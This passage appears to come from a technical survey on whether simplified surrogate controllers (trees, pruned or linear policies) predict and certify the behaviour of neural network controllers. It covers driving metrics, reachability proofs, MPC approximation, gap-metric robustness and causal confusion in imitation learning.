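They raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where the network is uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the answers varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. These figures may be too high, because the metric has tuned weights and many of the 82 variants are closely related, such as snapshots from the same training run. On long outdoor routes with a small remote-controlled car, the plain average action error tracked the driving score better than the weighted version.

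*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners from different research groups. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the planners, of −0.36 between the driving score and the distance from the planned path to the one an expert program drove. A perfect predictor would reach −1, since a smaller distance is better. But the seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14. For eight planners and a newer offline score, the rank correlation was 0.90.

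The newer score comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on recordings of real driving. It simulates the car following its planned path for four seconds, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording, and then combines five ratings between 0 and 1:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × safe distance in time + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort)/12.

This measure is therefore a very short rollout with a judgment of the result, not an action error, and most of the improvement probably comes from that. A plan far from the recorded path can be safe, and one close to it can clip a parked car. In *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposed planner's paths were farther from the recorded ones than an older planner's (0.97 against 0.73), but its driving score was higher (65.0 against 45.8).

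The score also has limits, even with a correlation of 0.90. In *NAVSIM*'s tests on 151 planners, the score tracked closed-loop results better than a distance-based score did. The match improved when the closed-loop test lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors build up over time. *NAVSIM* warns that a high score doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving, because four seconds is too short for errors to accumulate and the other road users never react. On Aich and colleagues' 82 variants, the score did worse than their uncertainty-weighted metric.

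With only eight planners, the correlation of 0.90 also has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The eight range from weak to excellent, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five with the highest offline scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. According to Wang and colleagues, a single planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, while some planners with adjacent ranks are only 2 points apart.

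Even a perfect ranking would not show how an individual planner fails. Of the eight planners, SafeDrive had the best ratings for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance. It ranked third offline but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to SafeDrive's caution, since the closed-loop test penalizes slow driving and the offline score hardly does. Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance, where all eight planners were close to perfect. SafeDrive's progress rating would have been a better guide to how it would fail than its overall score.

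The weak and strong correlations are therefore compatible. Distance from an expert's path is a poor predictor, and a short simulated rollout is a better one. Ranking a few very different planners is also much easier than predicting what any one of them will do on a given road.

### What a fidelity test should measure

The basic test for finding when a surrogate's behavior stops predicting the network's is a *paired rollout*, in which the surrogate and the network each run the plant from the same start with the same disturbances. If the network chooses its actions at random, the test also needs to compare runs of the network with different random draws, because we can't expect the surrogate to follow the network more closely than the network follows itself.

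Passing a few runs doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A version that passes all eight runs of a task, as in Irfan and colleagues' test, could still have a true failure rate of up to 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

For each pair, we can record the *first point of divergence*, the first step at which the two states differ by more than some amount that matters for the machine. We have to vary the starting state because it can greatly change this number. For example, with the policy u = −1.05x and the surrogate u = −0.98x on the doubling plant, and a threshold of 0.5, the paths diverge at step 8 from a start at 1, but only at step 198 from a start at 0.01.

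Irfan and colleagues list the first failure of each failing version, which allows a rough comparison of this kind. Treat the pruned network as a surrogate for its own 8-bit copy:

| Task | Pruned network | Pruned network, converted to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Small loop | invalid position at step 367 | invalid position at step 360 |
| Large loop | invalid position at step 1,312 | invalid position at step 1,314 |
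| Large loop, pedestrians | invalid position at step 248 | invalid position at step 430 |
| Large loop, stop sign | runs the stop line at step 149 | runs the stop line at step 150 |
| Large loop, both | stands still until time runs out | leaves the lane at step 3,227 |

The surrogate and the original policy have identical pass/fail results. A step-by-step comparison shows that the surrogate predicts the policy's behavior very well on three tasks, gets the timing wrong on the fourth, and predicts the wrong kind of failure on the fifth. One failure per task is weak evidence, but it is more informative than the pass/fail results.

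The point of divergence is often later than the mistake that caused it. To find the mistake, we can let the surrogate control the plant up to some step, then hand over to the network for the rest of the run. If the network recovers from a handover at step 60 but not at step 70, the surrogate made the decisive error between those steps. This test would suit the frozen car. If the original network drove off when it took over the stopped car, the fault would be in the 8-bit version's action at the line. If the original also stayed put, the car must have stopped in a place where the original never stops.

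Total success counts don't show whether a surrogate fails in the same episodes as the original policy. In the power-grid experiment, the network completed 37 episodes and the tree 59. If the tree completed every episode the network did, their outcomes differed in only 22 episodes, and the tree would be a fair predictor of the network's failures. But the totals are also consistent with the two completing entirely different episodes. Their outcomes would then differ in 96, and the tree would be a very poor predictor. Dmitruka and Freivalds could settle this from their existing runs by counting the episodes that both completed.

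Overall agreement on outcomes can mislead too when failures are rare. Suppose 100 paired runs come out like this:

| | Surrogate fails | Surrogate succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Network fails | 5 | 5 |
| Network succeeds | 5 | 85 |

The network and its surrogate each fail in 10 percent of runs, and their outcomes agree in 90 percent. But a surrogate that never failed would also agree with the network in 90 percent. It is more useful to report that this surrogate predicted half of the network's failures, and that half of its predicted failures were false alarms. Two failures should also be of the same kind to count as a match, since a car that freezes at a stop line and one that drives through it both fail the task.

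Neither policy failed in Al-Tamari and Kadour's 50 runs, so we can't tell from them whether the tree would fail where the network does. Harder tests would help, such as starting with the pole tilted by 8 or 10 degrees or pushing it mid-run. If the network recovers even from those, we can still compare how far the pole swings and how long it takes to settle under each policy.

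## When does a proof about the surrogate hold for the network?

A simulation covers only the starting states tested, while a proof covers every starting state in some set. Proofs are also much easier to compute for a small surrogate than for a large network. If the surrogate will replace the network in the machine, a proof about the surrogate is enough. If the network stays in control, someone has to show that the proof also holds for the network, and a high agreement score isn't enough to show that.

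### From close actions to safe states

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Choose a set of states and find the largest difference, ε, between the network's action and the surrogate's anywhere in that set.
2. Widen the surrogate's action from a single value to every value within ε of it.
3. Compute every state the plant can reach from the chosen starts if any action in the widened range may occur at each step. Engineers call this *reachability analysis*.
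4. Check that all the reachable states lie in the set from step 1. I will call this the containment check.

If the check succeeds, the network's path stays within the computed states. Anything true of all those states, such as the pole tilting no more than 12 degrees, is then true of the network's path.

For example, take the one-neuron network u = −1.5tanh(x) on the doubling plant, and let the surrogate be the linear law u = −1.3x. The surrogate's loop is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), so with an action error of up to ε the next state is at most 0.7|x| + ε from zero. The outcome depends on the set we choose:

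| Set of states | Largest action difference | Farthest next state | What follows for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 0.8 of zero | 0.05 | 0.61 | stays in the set and ends within 0.17 of zero |
| within 1.2 of zero | 0.31 | 1.15 | stays in the set and ends within 1.03 of zero |
| within 1.4 of zero | 0.49 | 1.47 | nothing, because the containment check fails |

A larger set covers more starting states but usually has a larger ε, which weakens the conclusion. We can partly offset this by repeating the argument on the smaller set where the state ends up. Here the two policies agree exactly at zero, so repeating the argument eventually proves that the state converges to zero.

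The check correctly fails for the largest set, because from 1.4 the network moves the state to 1.47, and the state never comes back. Without the check, someone could apply the smallest set's ε of 0.05 at 1.4 and produce an invalid proof that the next state is at most 1.03.

Without the containment check, the argument is circular, because the network's actions are known to be close to the surrogate's only while the state is in the set, and whether the state stays in the set depends on those actions. With the check, the argument can proceed one step at a time. The initial state is in the set, so the network's first action is in the widened range. The second state is therefore one of the computed states, and the check has already shown that all of those are in the set. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

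A failed check doesn't prove that the network is unsafe, because the widened loop includes paths that neither policy would take. With u = −1.05x as the surrogate, ε on the smallest set is 0.18 and the farthest next state is 0.94, so the check fails although the network hasn't changed. A good surrogate for this purpose is close to the network and brings the state back quickly by itself.

### A smaller network with a known error

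Balanced truncation comes with an error bound for linear controllers, but for neural networks the bound has to be computed separately. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) computes one for a large network and a smaller network that replaces it in the proof.

The difference between the two policy networks can be bounded by joining them into a single network. Both halves receive the same input, and no neuron in one half connects to the other. Extra layers that pass values along unchanged make the smaller network as deep as the larger one. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. The largest output of the joined network is then the largest difference between the two policies, and existing tools for analyzing a single network can bound it.

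Their test case is a car that follows another car on a motorway. The original network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the smaller one has two layers of 5. Both cars are travelling at about 30 meters per second, 83 to 86 meters apart, when the car in front brakes. The car behind must keep a gap of at least 10 meters plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. The network chooses a new acceleration every 0.01 seconds, so a proof covering three seconds of driving takes 300 rounds of widening and reachability analysis. Computing these took 12.4 seconds with the original network and 1.1 seconds with the smaller one. The 1.1 seconds presumably excludes the analysis of the joined network, which is bigger than either but needs analyzing only once.

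This makes the result looser. The largest difference is 1.02, about half the braking command of the car in front. In the paper's model, a command that is off by 1.02 in the same direction for all three seconds shifts the car's position by about 3.3 meters. That error is harmless at the start, when the gap is 30 meters above the limit, but it could leave a close case undecided.

The calculation needs two repairs before it counts as a proof. First, Xiang and Shao widen the action by only half the largest difference. If the small network always outputs 0 and the large one always outputs 1, the largest difference is 1, and a range from −0.5 to 0.5 excludes the large network's action. Second, their algorithm has no explicit containment check. In the motorway example, the states computed with the small network do enclose those computed with the large one, but they could confirm this only by running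 the slow calculation the method is meant to avoid. Using the full difference and adding the check would fix both problems but widen the computed range of gaps.

### Bounding the distance between two loops

Reachability analysis encloses the network's path but does not give its distance from the surrogate's path. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) bounds that distance directly. The method starts a trusted reference loop and the network's loop from the same state and subtracts one set of equations from the other. The difference starts at zero and can change only through effects in the plant that the reference leaves out or the network's departures from the ideal controller. The method describes each of these by an inequality, and a solver computes an upper bound on the resulting difference.

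Zenati and colleagues test the method on a robot arm with one joint. The reference is linear, so it treats gravity's torque as proportional to the arm's angle, although the torque is actually proportional to the sine of the angle. The network's torque stays within 0.2 of the ideal. The solver bounds the difference between the two paths at 5.7 percent of their combined size, where a path's size is the square root of the sum over time of its squared angle. In two simulated runs the difference peaked at about 4.5 and 5.1 percent, so this bound is unusually tight. They convert it to 12 percent of the size of the reference path alone, but solving their inequality exactly gives about 8.4 percent.

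Because the measure adds up over time, it can miss a short, large deviation in a long run. The paper also derives a bound on the largest momentary deviation, but the software used could not compute it. The percentage is also meaningful only if the network's error vanishes when the reference is at rest. A constant torque error would hold the arm away from zero while the reference stayed there, which counts as a 100 percent difference by this measure. The paper's inequality for gravity covers only angles within 90 degrees of zero, so a complete proof would again need to check that the angle stays within the range covered.

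For a readable surrogate, the natural reference is the surrogate's own feedback loop. The bound would then limit how far the network's trajectory can stray from the one the surrogate predicts. But the reference has to be the right one. In a second test, a spacecraft landing on Mars, the reference is itself a surrogate, a linear approximation of the Apollo program's guidance law, so a bound on the distance to it isn't yet a bound on the distance to the real guidance law.

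### When the original is an optimizer

In model predictive control, the network is the surrogate, and the original is an optimizer that plans several steps ahead at every time step. Engineers can prove that the optimizer keeps the plant within its limits, and they want the proof to hold for the much faster network. They can also redesign the optimizer to tolerate the network's errors, which they couldn't do if the original were a finished network.

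They first choose an ε and design the optimizer as if its action could be wrong by that much. An error made now can grow over the following steps, so the optimizer keeps its planned states away from the limits, and farther away the later they come in the plan. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the safety distance after n steps is

(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) × Mε,

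where L caps how fast the next state can change with the current state, and M caps how fast it can change with the action. The optimizer also leaves a strip of width ε unused at each end of the action range. With these precautions, if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, whatever the errors up to ε. The states that have a safe plan serve as the set in the four-step argument, and they pass the containment check by design.

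Tolerance can considerably narrow the range of permitted states. For a drone that moves up and down, with an ε of 3 newtons and plans of 30 steps, the safety distance at the end of the plan cuts the permitted range of heights by 31 percent and the range of speeds by 37 percent.

It remains to show that the network stays within ε of the optimizer in every state, including those between the training points. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* gives the condition. Suppose every state lies within a distance δ of some training point. With L_opt and L_net as the Lipschitz constants of the optimizer and the network, the network stays within ε if

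(L_opt + L_net) × δ + (largest error at the training points) ≤ ε.

Solving for δ tells an engineer how dense the training data must be before any training starts. The two papers contain three tests:

| | Pendulum (2025) | Drone (2026) | Chemical reactor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Tolerated action error | none chosen | 3 N, or 5% of the action range | 0.05 mol/L, or 10% of the range |
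| Training points | 350 | 1,231,052 | 6,417,883 |
| Largest error at training points | 1.82 N·m | 1.92 N | 0.0014 mol/L |
| Largest error while in control | 0.65 N·m | below 3 N | 0.00086 mol/L |
| Steps that broke a limit | 40% | none | none |

The pendulum column is for the better of two networks. The other had an error of 3.23 at its worst training point and broke a limit in 47 percent of steps. Both swung the pendulum up and balanced it, so both would have passed a test of stability alone.

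The violations in the pendulum test don't contradict the theory, because the test compared two training methods and did not use an optimizer built to tolerate errors. The data were also far too sparse for any guarantee. Any arrangement of 350 points in that state space leaves some state at least 0.15 away from all of them. The better network's Lipschitz constant is 208, which allows an error of more than 30 newton-meters, about three times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum. The real error was about fifty times smaller, which shows how cautious this kind of bound is.

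The reactor test is the most complete. The optimizer adjusts the concentration of one incoming chemical to keep four concentrations within fixed limits. The condition above required a training point within 0.006 of every state, which is why training used 6.4 million points. In 100 runs of 160 steps, each from a new starting state, the network never broke a limit, and its largest error was 58 times smaller than the tolerated error. The network took 0.6 milliseconds to compute each action, compared with 21 milliseconds for the optimizer.

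Its guarantee holds *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. The condition requires the optimizer's action to vary smoothly between the state and its training point, but the action may bend or jump at boundaries in the state space where a different limit starts to restrict the plan. With small random disturbances in the plant, the chance of landing exactly on a boundary is zero.

I find two other assumptions more worrying. First, the nearest training point has to lie in the same smooth region as the state, which dense data alone do not ensure. Second, the proof takes the optimizer's Lipschitz constant to be 3.15, an estimate from 10,000 sampled states. Sampling can miss the steepest places, so the true value may be higher. The condition above allows a constant as high as 4.6, because the network fitted its training points more closely than the proof required.

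The number of training points is the main obstacle to using this method on larger machines. The reactor needed roughly 50 points along each of its four dimensions. At the same density, six dimensions would need about 16 billion points in total.

On linear plants, a solver can find the exact worst difference between the optimizer and a ReLU network, so Fabiani and Goulart need neither dense data nor an estimated constant. They computed this difference for six mass-spring systems with four to eight state variables, using networks of 41 to 73 neurons. The worst error was 3.5 to 760 times smaller than their loosest limit for convergence to a neighborhood of the target. The solver also returns the state where the worst error occurs, and they suggest adding it to the training data. Anyone fitting a readable surrogate could do the same.

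### Trees that agree in most states

A decision tree that picks one of a few actions either matches the network or doesn't, whereas a surrogate that outputs a force can be slightly wrong. A strict proof about the network would have to allow, at each leaf of the tree, every action the network takes on any input that reaches that leaf. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) is less strict and relies on a high rate of agreement between the tree and the network.

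Farooq and Iqbal simulated five drones that search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other short coded messages. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. The researchers fitted a tree with about 1,800 tests to each drone's network, using hand-designed inputs such as the distance to the nearest target. On 20,000 held-out decisions, the trees chose the same action as the network 97.9 percent of the time. With only the drones' raw observations as inputs, agreement was 78.2 percent. For teams of seven drones, it was 96.8 percent.

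They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process, and checked 18 properties. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties. For example, the probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3 percent, against a limit of 1 percent. The other two failed. The drones found all three targets in 43.8 percent of episodes, below the required 50 percent, and did not divide up their roles often enough.

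Farooq and Iqbal carry such a result over to the networks by proving that the network's probability of failure is at most the tree's probability plus the number of steps times the mismatch rate. They use the same counting argument as Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation. With 200 steps and a mismatch rate of 2.1 percent, the bound is 4.2, which they acknowledge is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound would be about 21 if we counted mismatches by any of the five drones.

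To guarantee a collision rate below 1 percent, even a single tree would have to differ from its network in no more than one decision in about 28,600. Perfect agreement on 20,000 held-out decisions would not be enough to establish this level of agreement.

An average mismatch rate doesn't show where the mismatches occur, and one wrong move can cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7 percent of the mismatches, or about 0.15 percent of all decisions, occurred when another drone was within two cells. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often drones get that close. If they do so in 7 percent of decisions, the tree is as accurate there as elsewhere, but if they do so in only 0.5 percent, the tree is wrong in almost 30 percent of the decisions that matter most.

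Their best evidence about the networks comes from running them for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2 percent of episodes. The three safety figures they compare were all within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated for the model of the trees, and the networks were slightly safer on each. The gap was wider for the chance of finding all the targets, which was 48.2 percent for the networks and 43.8 percent for the model. These runs are good evidence that the networks rarely collide, but that evidence doesn't depend on the trees. The trees are more useful for inspection, because an auditor can trace the paths to collision-prone leaves in pieces of 8 to 15 nodes.

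The PRISM model also differs from the tree. It sometimes replaces a leaf's action with a random one, to imitate the network's disagreement with the tree, and it represents neighboring drones by statistics from 1,000 runs. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that these approximations err on the safe side. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in the neighbor statistics could raise the collision rate by up to 1.68 percentage points. They describe the total as still well below the 1 percent limit, but an increase of 1.68 points would exceed that limit by itself.

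They propose replacing each estimated probability in the model with an interval. They expect this to raise the calculated collision rate from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, which is still under the limit. This is the same widening step as before, applied to probabilities instead of forces, and the result would hold with a stated statistical confidence.

### Pruned networks, large networks and cameras

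When the surrogate is a pruned copy of the network, a bound on the action error can come straight from the weights. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, uses the *spectral norm* of a weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. If pruning changes one layer's matrix by an amount with norm d, the action changes by at most

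d × (size of the input) × (product of the other layers' norms),

plus similar terms for the constants that earlier layers add. This holds for every input up to a given size and needs no data and no test runs.

Because the bound multiplies layer norms, it grows very quickly with depth. If every layer has a norm of 3, a change of 0.1 in one layer of a four-layer network can alter the action by up to 2.7 for an input of size 1. With eight layers, the bound is 219. Actual changes are probably much smaller, since few inputs are stretched by the maximum amount in every layer, but Shamrai reports no experiments that measure how much smaller.

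For several pruned layers, Shamrai adds up the separate bounds, but the sum can be too small. Take two layers with a single weight of 1 each, and raise both weights by 0.1. For an input of 1, the output rises from 1 to 1.21, while the summed bound allows a change of only 0.20. Using the new norms for layers that have already changed would fix this. Shamrai also notes that the result covers the action at one moment, not the trajectory. It therefore supplies only the ε. The widening, the reachability analysis and the containment check still have to be done.

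Exact bounds are tighter but slow to compute. Fabiani and Goulart's solver took 13 seconds for a network of 41 neurons on a plant with four state variables. Its slowest case, with 63 neurons, took 35 minutes. The driving network in Irfan and colleagues' compression study had hidden layers of 256 units each, and networks that process camera images are far larger.

Camera input adds a problem besides size. The surrogate may be a simple law that uses the car's true position, while the network receives an image taken from that position. Bounding the difference exactly would require the worst case over every image the camera could produce there, and nobody has an equation for that. Without such an equation, *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) replaces the image-based controller with one that uses the exact state, computes the set of states that this simpler loop can reach, and enlarges the set to allow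 for the approximation error. Its conclusion about whether the original controller reaches its goal in time holds with statistical confidence rather than certainty.

The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the engineer samples states or whole runs. If the error is below ε in 300 randomly chosen states, we can be 95 percent confident that it exceeds ε in at most 1 percent of states. Over 200 steps, a 1 percent exception rate gives a ceiling above 1, as it did for the drones' trees. Sampling whole runs is better. An engineer can let the network drive from 300 random starts and record the largest action difference in each run. If all 300 stay below ε, we can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of starts lead to a run that ever exceeds it. In all the other runs, the network's path stays inside the computed states, and no containment check is needed because the engineer measured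 the error along the network's own path. The conclusion covers only starts, lighting and weather drawn in the same way as in those 300 runs.

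## What happens when the inputs or the environment change?

Take the doubling plant again, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) with a = 2, and let the network's policy be u = −1.05x. Suppose that wear or a heavier load raises a slightly. The table gives the loop factor for the network and two surrogates:

| Plant factor a | Network, u = −1.05x | Surrogate, u = −1.02x | Surrogate, u = −1.12x |
|---|---|---|---|
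| 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2.03 | 0.98 | 1.01, unstable | 0.91 |
| 2.06 | 1.01, unstable | 1.04, unstable | 0.94 |

All three policies stabilize the original plant. At a = 2.03, the surrogate u = −1.02x predicts a failure that doesn't occur with the network. At a = 2.06, the surrogate u = −1.12x predicts that the system will settle, but with the network, deviations grow by 1 percent per step.

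A surrogate that misses a failure is usually more dangerous than one that raises a false alarm. After a false alarm, someone tests the network on the changed plant, finds that it works, and loses an afternoon. When the surrogate wrongly predicts that the network will work, people tend to put the machine into service without further testing. The failure may then take a while to appear, since a deviation of 0.01 that grows by 1 percent per step needs about 460 steps to reach 1.

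Tuning a surrogate for reward can make it more likely to miss the network's failures, because a surrogate that controls the plant better than the network does may also keep working under changes that make the network fail.

A known error bound gives some protection. If an engineer knows that the network's gain is within 0.07 of the surrogate's 1.12, the network's gain could be as low as 1.05. The engineer can then guarantee that the network will work only while a is below 2.05, the value at which the network does fail.

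### Measuring change by its effect on the loop

Most plants and policies differ in more than one number, so we need a common scale for how much the plant has changed and how much the surrogate differs from the network. A system's *graph* is the set of all pairs of finite-energy input and output signals that it allows. The *gap metric* is the sine of the largest angle between two graphs. It is 0 for identical systems and never exceeds 1.

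*Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time* (Georgiou and Smith, 2008) gives the main reason for using the gap metric. If a controller stabilizes a plant, a sequence of other plants approaches that plant in the gap metric exactly when the controller also stabilizes every plant far enough along the sequence and their closed-loop responses approach the original response.

The *ν-gap* (nu-gap), which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced, is never larger than the gap and is easier to compute. For two systems with one input, one output and frequency responses G₁ and G₂, it is the peak over all frequencies of

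|G₁ − G₂| / √((1 + |G₁|²)(1 + |G₂|²)),

provided that the pair passes a winding-number test. If the pair fails the test, the ν-gap is 1.

The plant 1/(s+1) and the model 1/s behaved alike under strong feedback and very differently under weak feedback, and the ν-gap reflects this. If we count the controller's gain as part of the plant, the ν-gap is 0.01 between 100/(s+1) and 100/s, and 0.995 between 0.1/(s+1) and 0.1/s. But the ν-gap also depends on how we scale the signals, so a gap of 0.2 means little unless the units have been chosen sensibly.

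The winding-number test detects systems that respond similarly at every frequency but differ in their unstable modes. One example is the law from indirect identification that closely matched the network's response but made the state double at every step. Its ν-gap from the network is 1.

The *margin* b of a loop uses the same scale. Disturb the plant's input and output together, and find the largest possible ratio of the plant's resulting signals to the disturbances. Then b is 1 divided by that ratio, or 0 if the loop is unstable. For a plant G with one input and one output and a controller K, it is the smallest value over all frequencies of

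|1 − GK| / √((1 + |G|²)(1 + |K|²)).

On the doubling plant, the smallest value occurs for constant signals, where everything reduces to angles between straight lines. To hold the state constant, the plant needs the action u = (1 − a)x, which is a line of slope −1 when a = 2. Each policy is a line as well. Here they are in order of steepness:

| Line | Angle from the horizontal |
|---|---|
| Plant with a = 2 | 45.00° |
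| Surrogate u = −1.02x | 45.57° |
| Plant with a = 2.03 | 45.85° |
| Network u = −1.05x | 46.40° |
| Plant with a = 2.06 | 46.67° |
| Surrogate u = −1.12x | 48.24° |

In this range, a policy stabilizes a plant if the policy's line is steeper than the plant's. If the lines coincide, the policy holds the state where it is instead of returning it to zero. The network's line is 1.40° steeper than the original plant's, and b is the sine of that angle, 0.024. The surrogate u = −1.02x is 0.83° less steep than the network, which leaves a margin of 0.57°. Changing a to 2.03 steepens the plant's line by 0.85°, more than that margin, so the loop fails.

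### One budget for surrogate error and plant change

Li Qiu and Edward Davison proved in 1992 that the same bookkeeping works for linear systems in general. Zhao, Khong and Qiu (2020), in *Stabilization of Cascaded Two-Port Networked Systems with Simultaneous Nonlinear Uncertainties*, state the condition as

arcsin(plant gap) + arcsin(controller gap) < arcsin(b).

The formula uses arcsines because sines, unlike the angles themselves, add only approximately. Suppose the network's loop has b = 0.4 and the surrogate's gap from the network is 0.2. The arcsines are 23.6° and 11.5°, and their difference is 12.0°, which has a sine of about 0.21. The surrogate is therefore guaranteed to stabilize any plant within 0.21 of the original, while the network is guaranteed to stabilize any plant within 0.4.

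For plant changes between 0.21 and 0.4, the surrogate may predict a failure that does not occur in the network. Beyond 0.4, the condition guarantees nothing about the network, which could fail even if the surrogate remains stable.

To guard against that, we can start from the surrogate's own margin instead, which is often easy to compute because the surrogate is simple. If the surrogate's loop has b = 0.4 and the network is within 0.2 of the surrogate, then the network tolerates plant changes up to 0.21. With the surrogate u = −1.12x on the doubling plant, the surrogate's line is 3.24° from the plant's and 1.84° from the network's. The remaining 1.40° corresponds to a = 2.05, which is again the point where the network fails.

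Stability alone doesn't mean the surrogate behaves much like the network, though. Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, quotes a bound on how much the loop's response can change when the plant does. The bound is the gap divided by the product of the old and new margins. Plant and controller play symmetric roles in the formula for b, so it also covers a change of controller. In the example with b = 0.4, the surrogate's margin could be as low as 0.21, which gives a bound of 0.2/(0.4 × 0.21), or about 2.4. The original response peaks at only 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the surrogate could comfortably satisfy the stability condition and still react to a push quite differently from the network.

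Like the small-gain condition, this one is exact only in the worst case. If the two arcsines add up to arcsin(b) or more, then *some* plant and controller within those distances form an unstable loop, but the actual pair may still be stable. The surrogate u = −1.12x exceeds the 1.40° limit by itself, yet it stabilizes the original plant because its error is in the harmless direction.

The condition also requires both the plant and the controller to be linear. Zhao and colleagues extend it to allow nonlinear distortion in the signals between them, and point out that certain nonlinear controllers are equivalent to a linear controller whose signals pass through a distorting channel. A network that stays close to a linear law might fit that description, but the distortion would still have to be bounded for every signal, which no recording can establish.

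The size of the shared budget also depends on the plant. Georgiou and Smith compute the largest margin that any controller could achieve for a simple model of a bicycle. With ordinary front-wheel steering, the bicycle is not too hard to control. With rear-wheel steering, the best possible margin is very small at low speed and zero at 1.5 meters per second, because at that speed steering has no effect on the motion by which the bicycle falls over. The margin rises again at higher speeds. A surrogate of a rider could therefore be accurate enough at high speed but much too crude as the bicycle slows down, even if its error stays the same.

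### Random changes and unknown plants

A guarantee against the worst plant within some distance can be too cautious when most changes are small. Renganathan treats the plant's parameters as random, with a normal distribution, so the gap between the old plant and the new one is random too. If the average gap is below b, the controller stabilizes the new plant with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−(b − average gap)² / (2σ²L²)),

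where σ is the standard deviation of each parameter and L caps how fast the gap can change as the parameters change.

In the paper's example, the original plant is 1/(s+1), b is 0.707 and the average gap is 0.303. The formula guarantees stability with a probability of 55.6 percent. The gap stayed below b in 97.8 percent of 10,000 random draws. Even that figure understates the probability of stability, because a plant whose gap exceeds b can still be stable. For a plant this simple, we can calculate the actual probability from the given distribution, and it is above 99.9 percent.

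The theory covers only plants that are stable without control, which rules out the doubling plant and the cart-pole. The engineer also has to know how the parameters vary. To use the bound for a surrogate of the original controller, we would have to subtract the surrogate's share from b, as before.

All of this assumes that someone can compute the gap, which normally takes a model of the changed plant. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, estimate the ν-gap from experiments instead:

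1. Feed the same random signal into both systems and record the outputs.
2. At each frequency, compute the normalized difference from the ν-gap formula.
3. Build a new input that is strongest where the difference is largest, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the input concentrates on the frequency where the systems differ most, and its strength gives the ν-gap. The method checks the winding-number condition during the early rounds, while the input still covers many frequencies.

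The estimates for simulated gas turbines closely matched those from standard software that is given both models. The method is for linear systems with one input and one output, and Guerrero and colleagues have tested it only in simulation. They suggest using it to compare two unknown systems, such as a pair of valves. It could also compare a network with its surrogate, but the result for a nonlinear network would depend on the size of the test signal.

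### When two observations stop agreeing

An input shift does not change the plant, but it can make two policies disagree even if they agreed everywhere before. Suppose the doubling plant has two sensors that always show the same number before the shift, and the network reads sensor 1 while the surrogate reads sensor 2. The recorded-state error and the rollout error are then both zero.

If sensor 2 then sticks at zero, the surrogate applies no control and the state doubles at every step, although the network would still have worked. If sensor 1 sticks instead, the network fails, but the surrogate predicts that it will work. More recordings with two working sensors wouldn't help, because the two inputs don't vary independently.

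Something similar happens in the video game Pong. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on the game's images can come to rely on the opponent's paddle. These networks play very well in ordinary games, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, such a network failed even to catch the ball. Another of their test versions has an opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball.

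Suppose someone fits a tree to one of these networks, using the ball's position and speed as inputs because a sensible player would use them. The tree could match the network closely in ordinary games. But when the opponent is hidden, the tree would keep catching the ball, so it would not predict the network's failure.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem while inspecting policies that are readable by design. Their system lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as the distance between two of them, and then chooses an action with a decision tree built from a small network. The opponent's paddle was one of the inputs, so a reader could see the tree using it. The researchers then removed the paddle's distance from the inputs and trained agents that relied on the ball.

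Pictures of what a network attends to are a less reliable guide. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examines a Pong network that beat the computer opponent in over 95 percent of games. Its maps of important pixels suggest that the network attended to little besides its own paddle while the ball approached. The paper attributes this to the completely predictable movement of the ball and the opponent, and concludes that the network had overfitted to that opponent. This may well be right, but the maps alone don't test it. Delfosse and colleagues report a network whose maps suggested sensible reasons for its actions, but whose performance collapsed when they hid the opponent.

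### Copying the effect instead of the cause

Imitation-learning researchers call this problem *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. Like the earlier car that copied its own previous action, this policy predicts the recorded braking very well but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. The same training on images with the dashboard masked produces a policy that responds to pedestrians.

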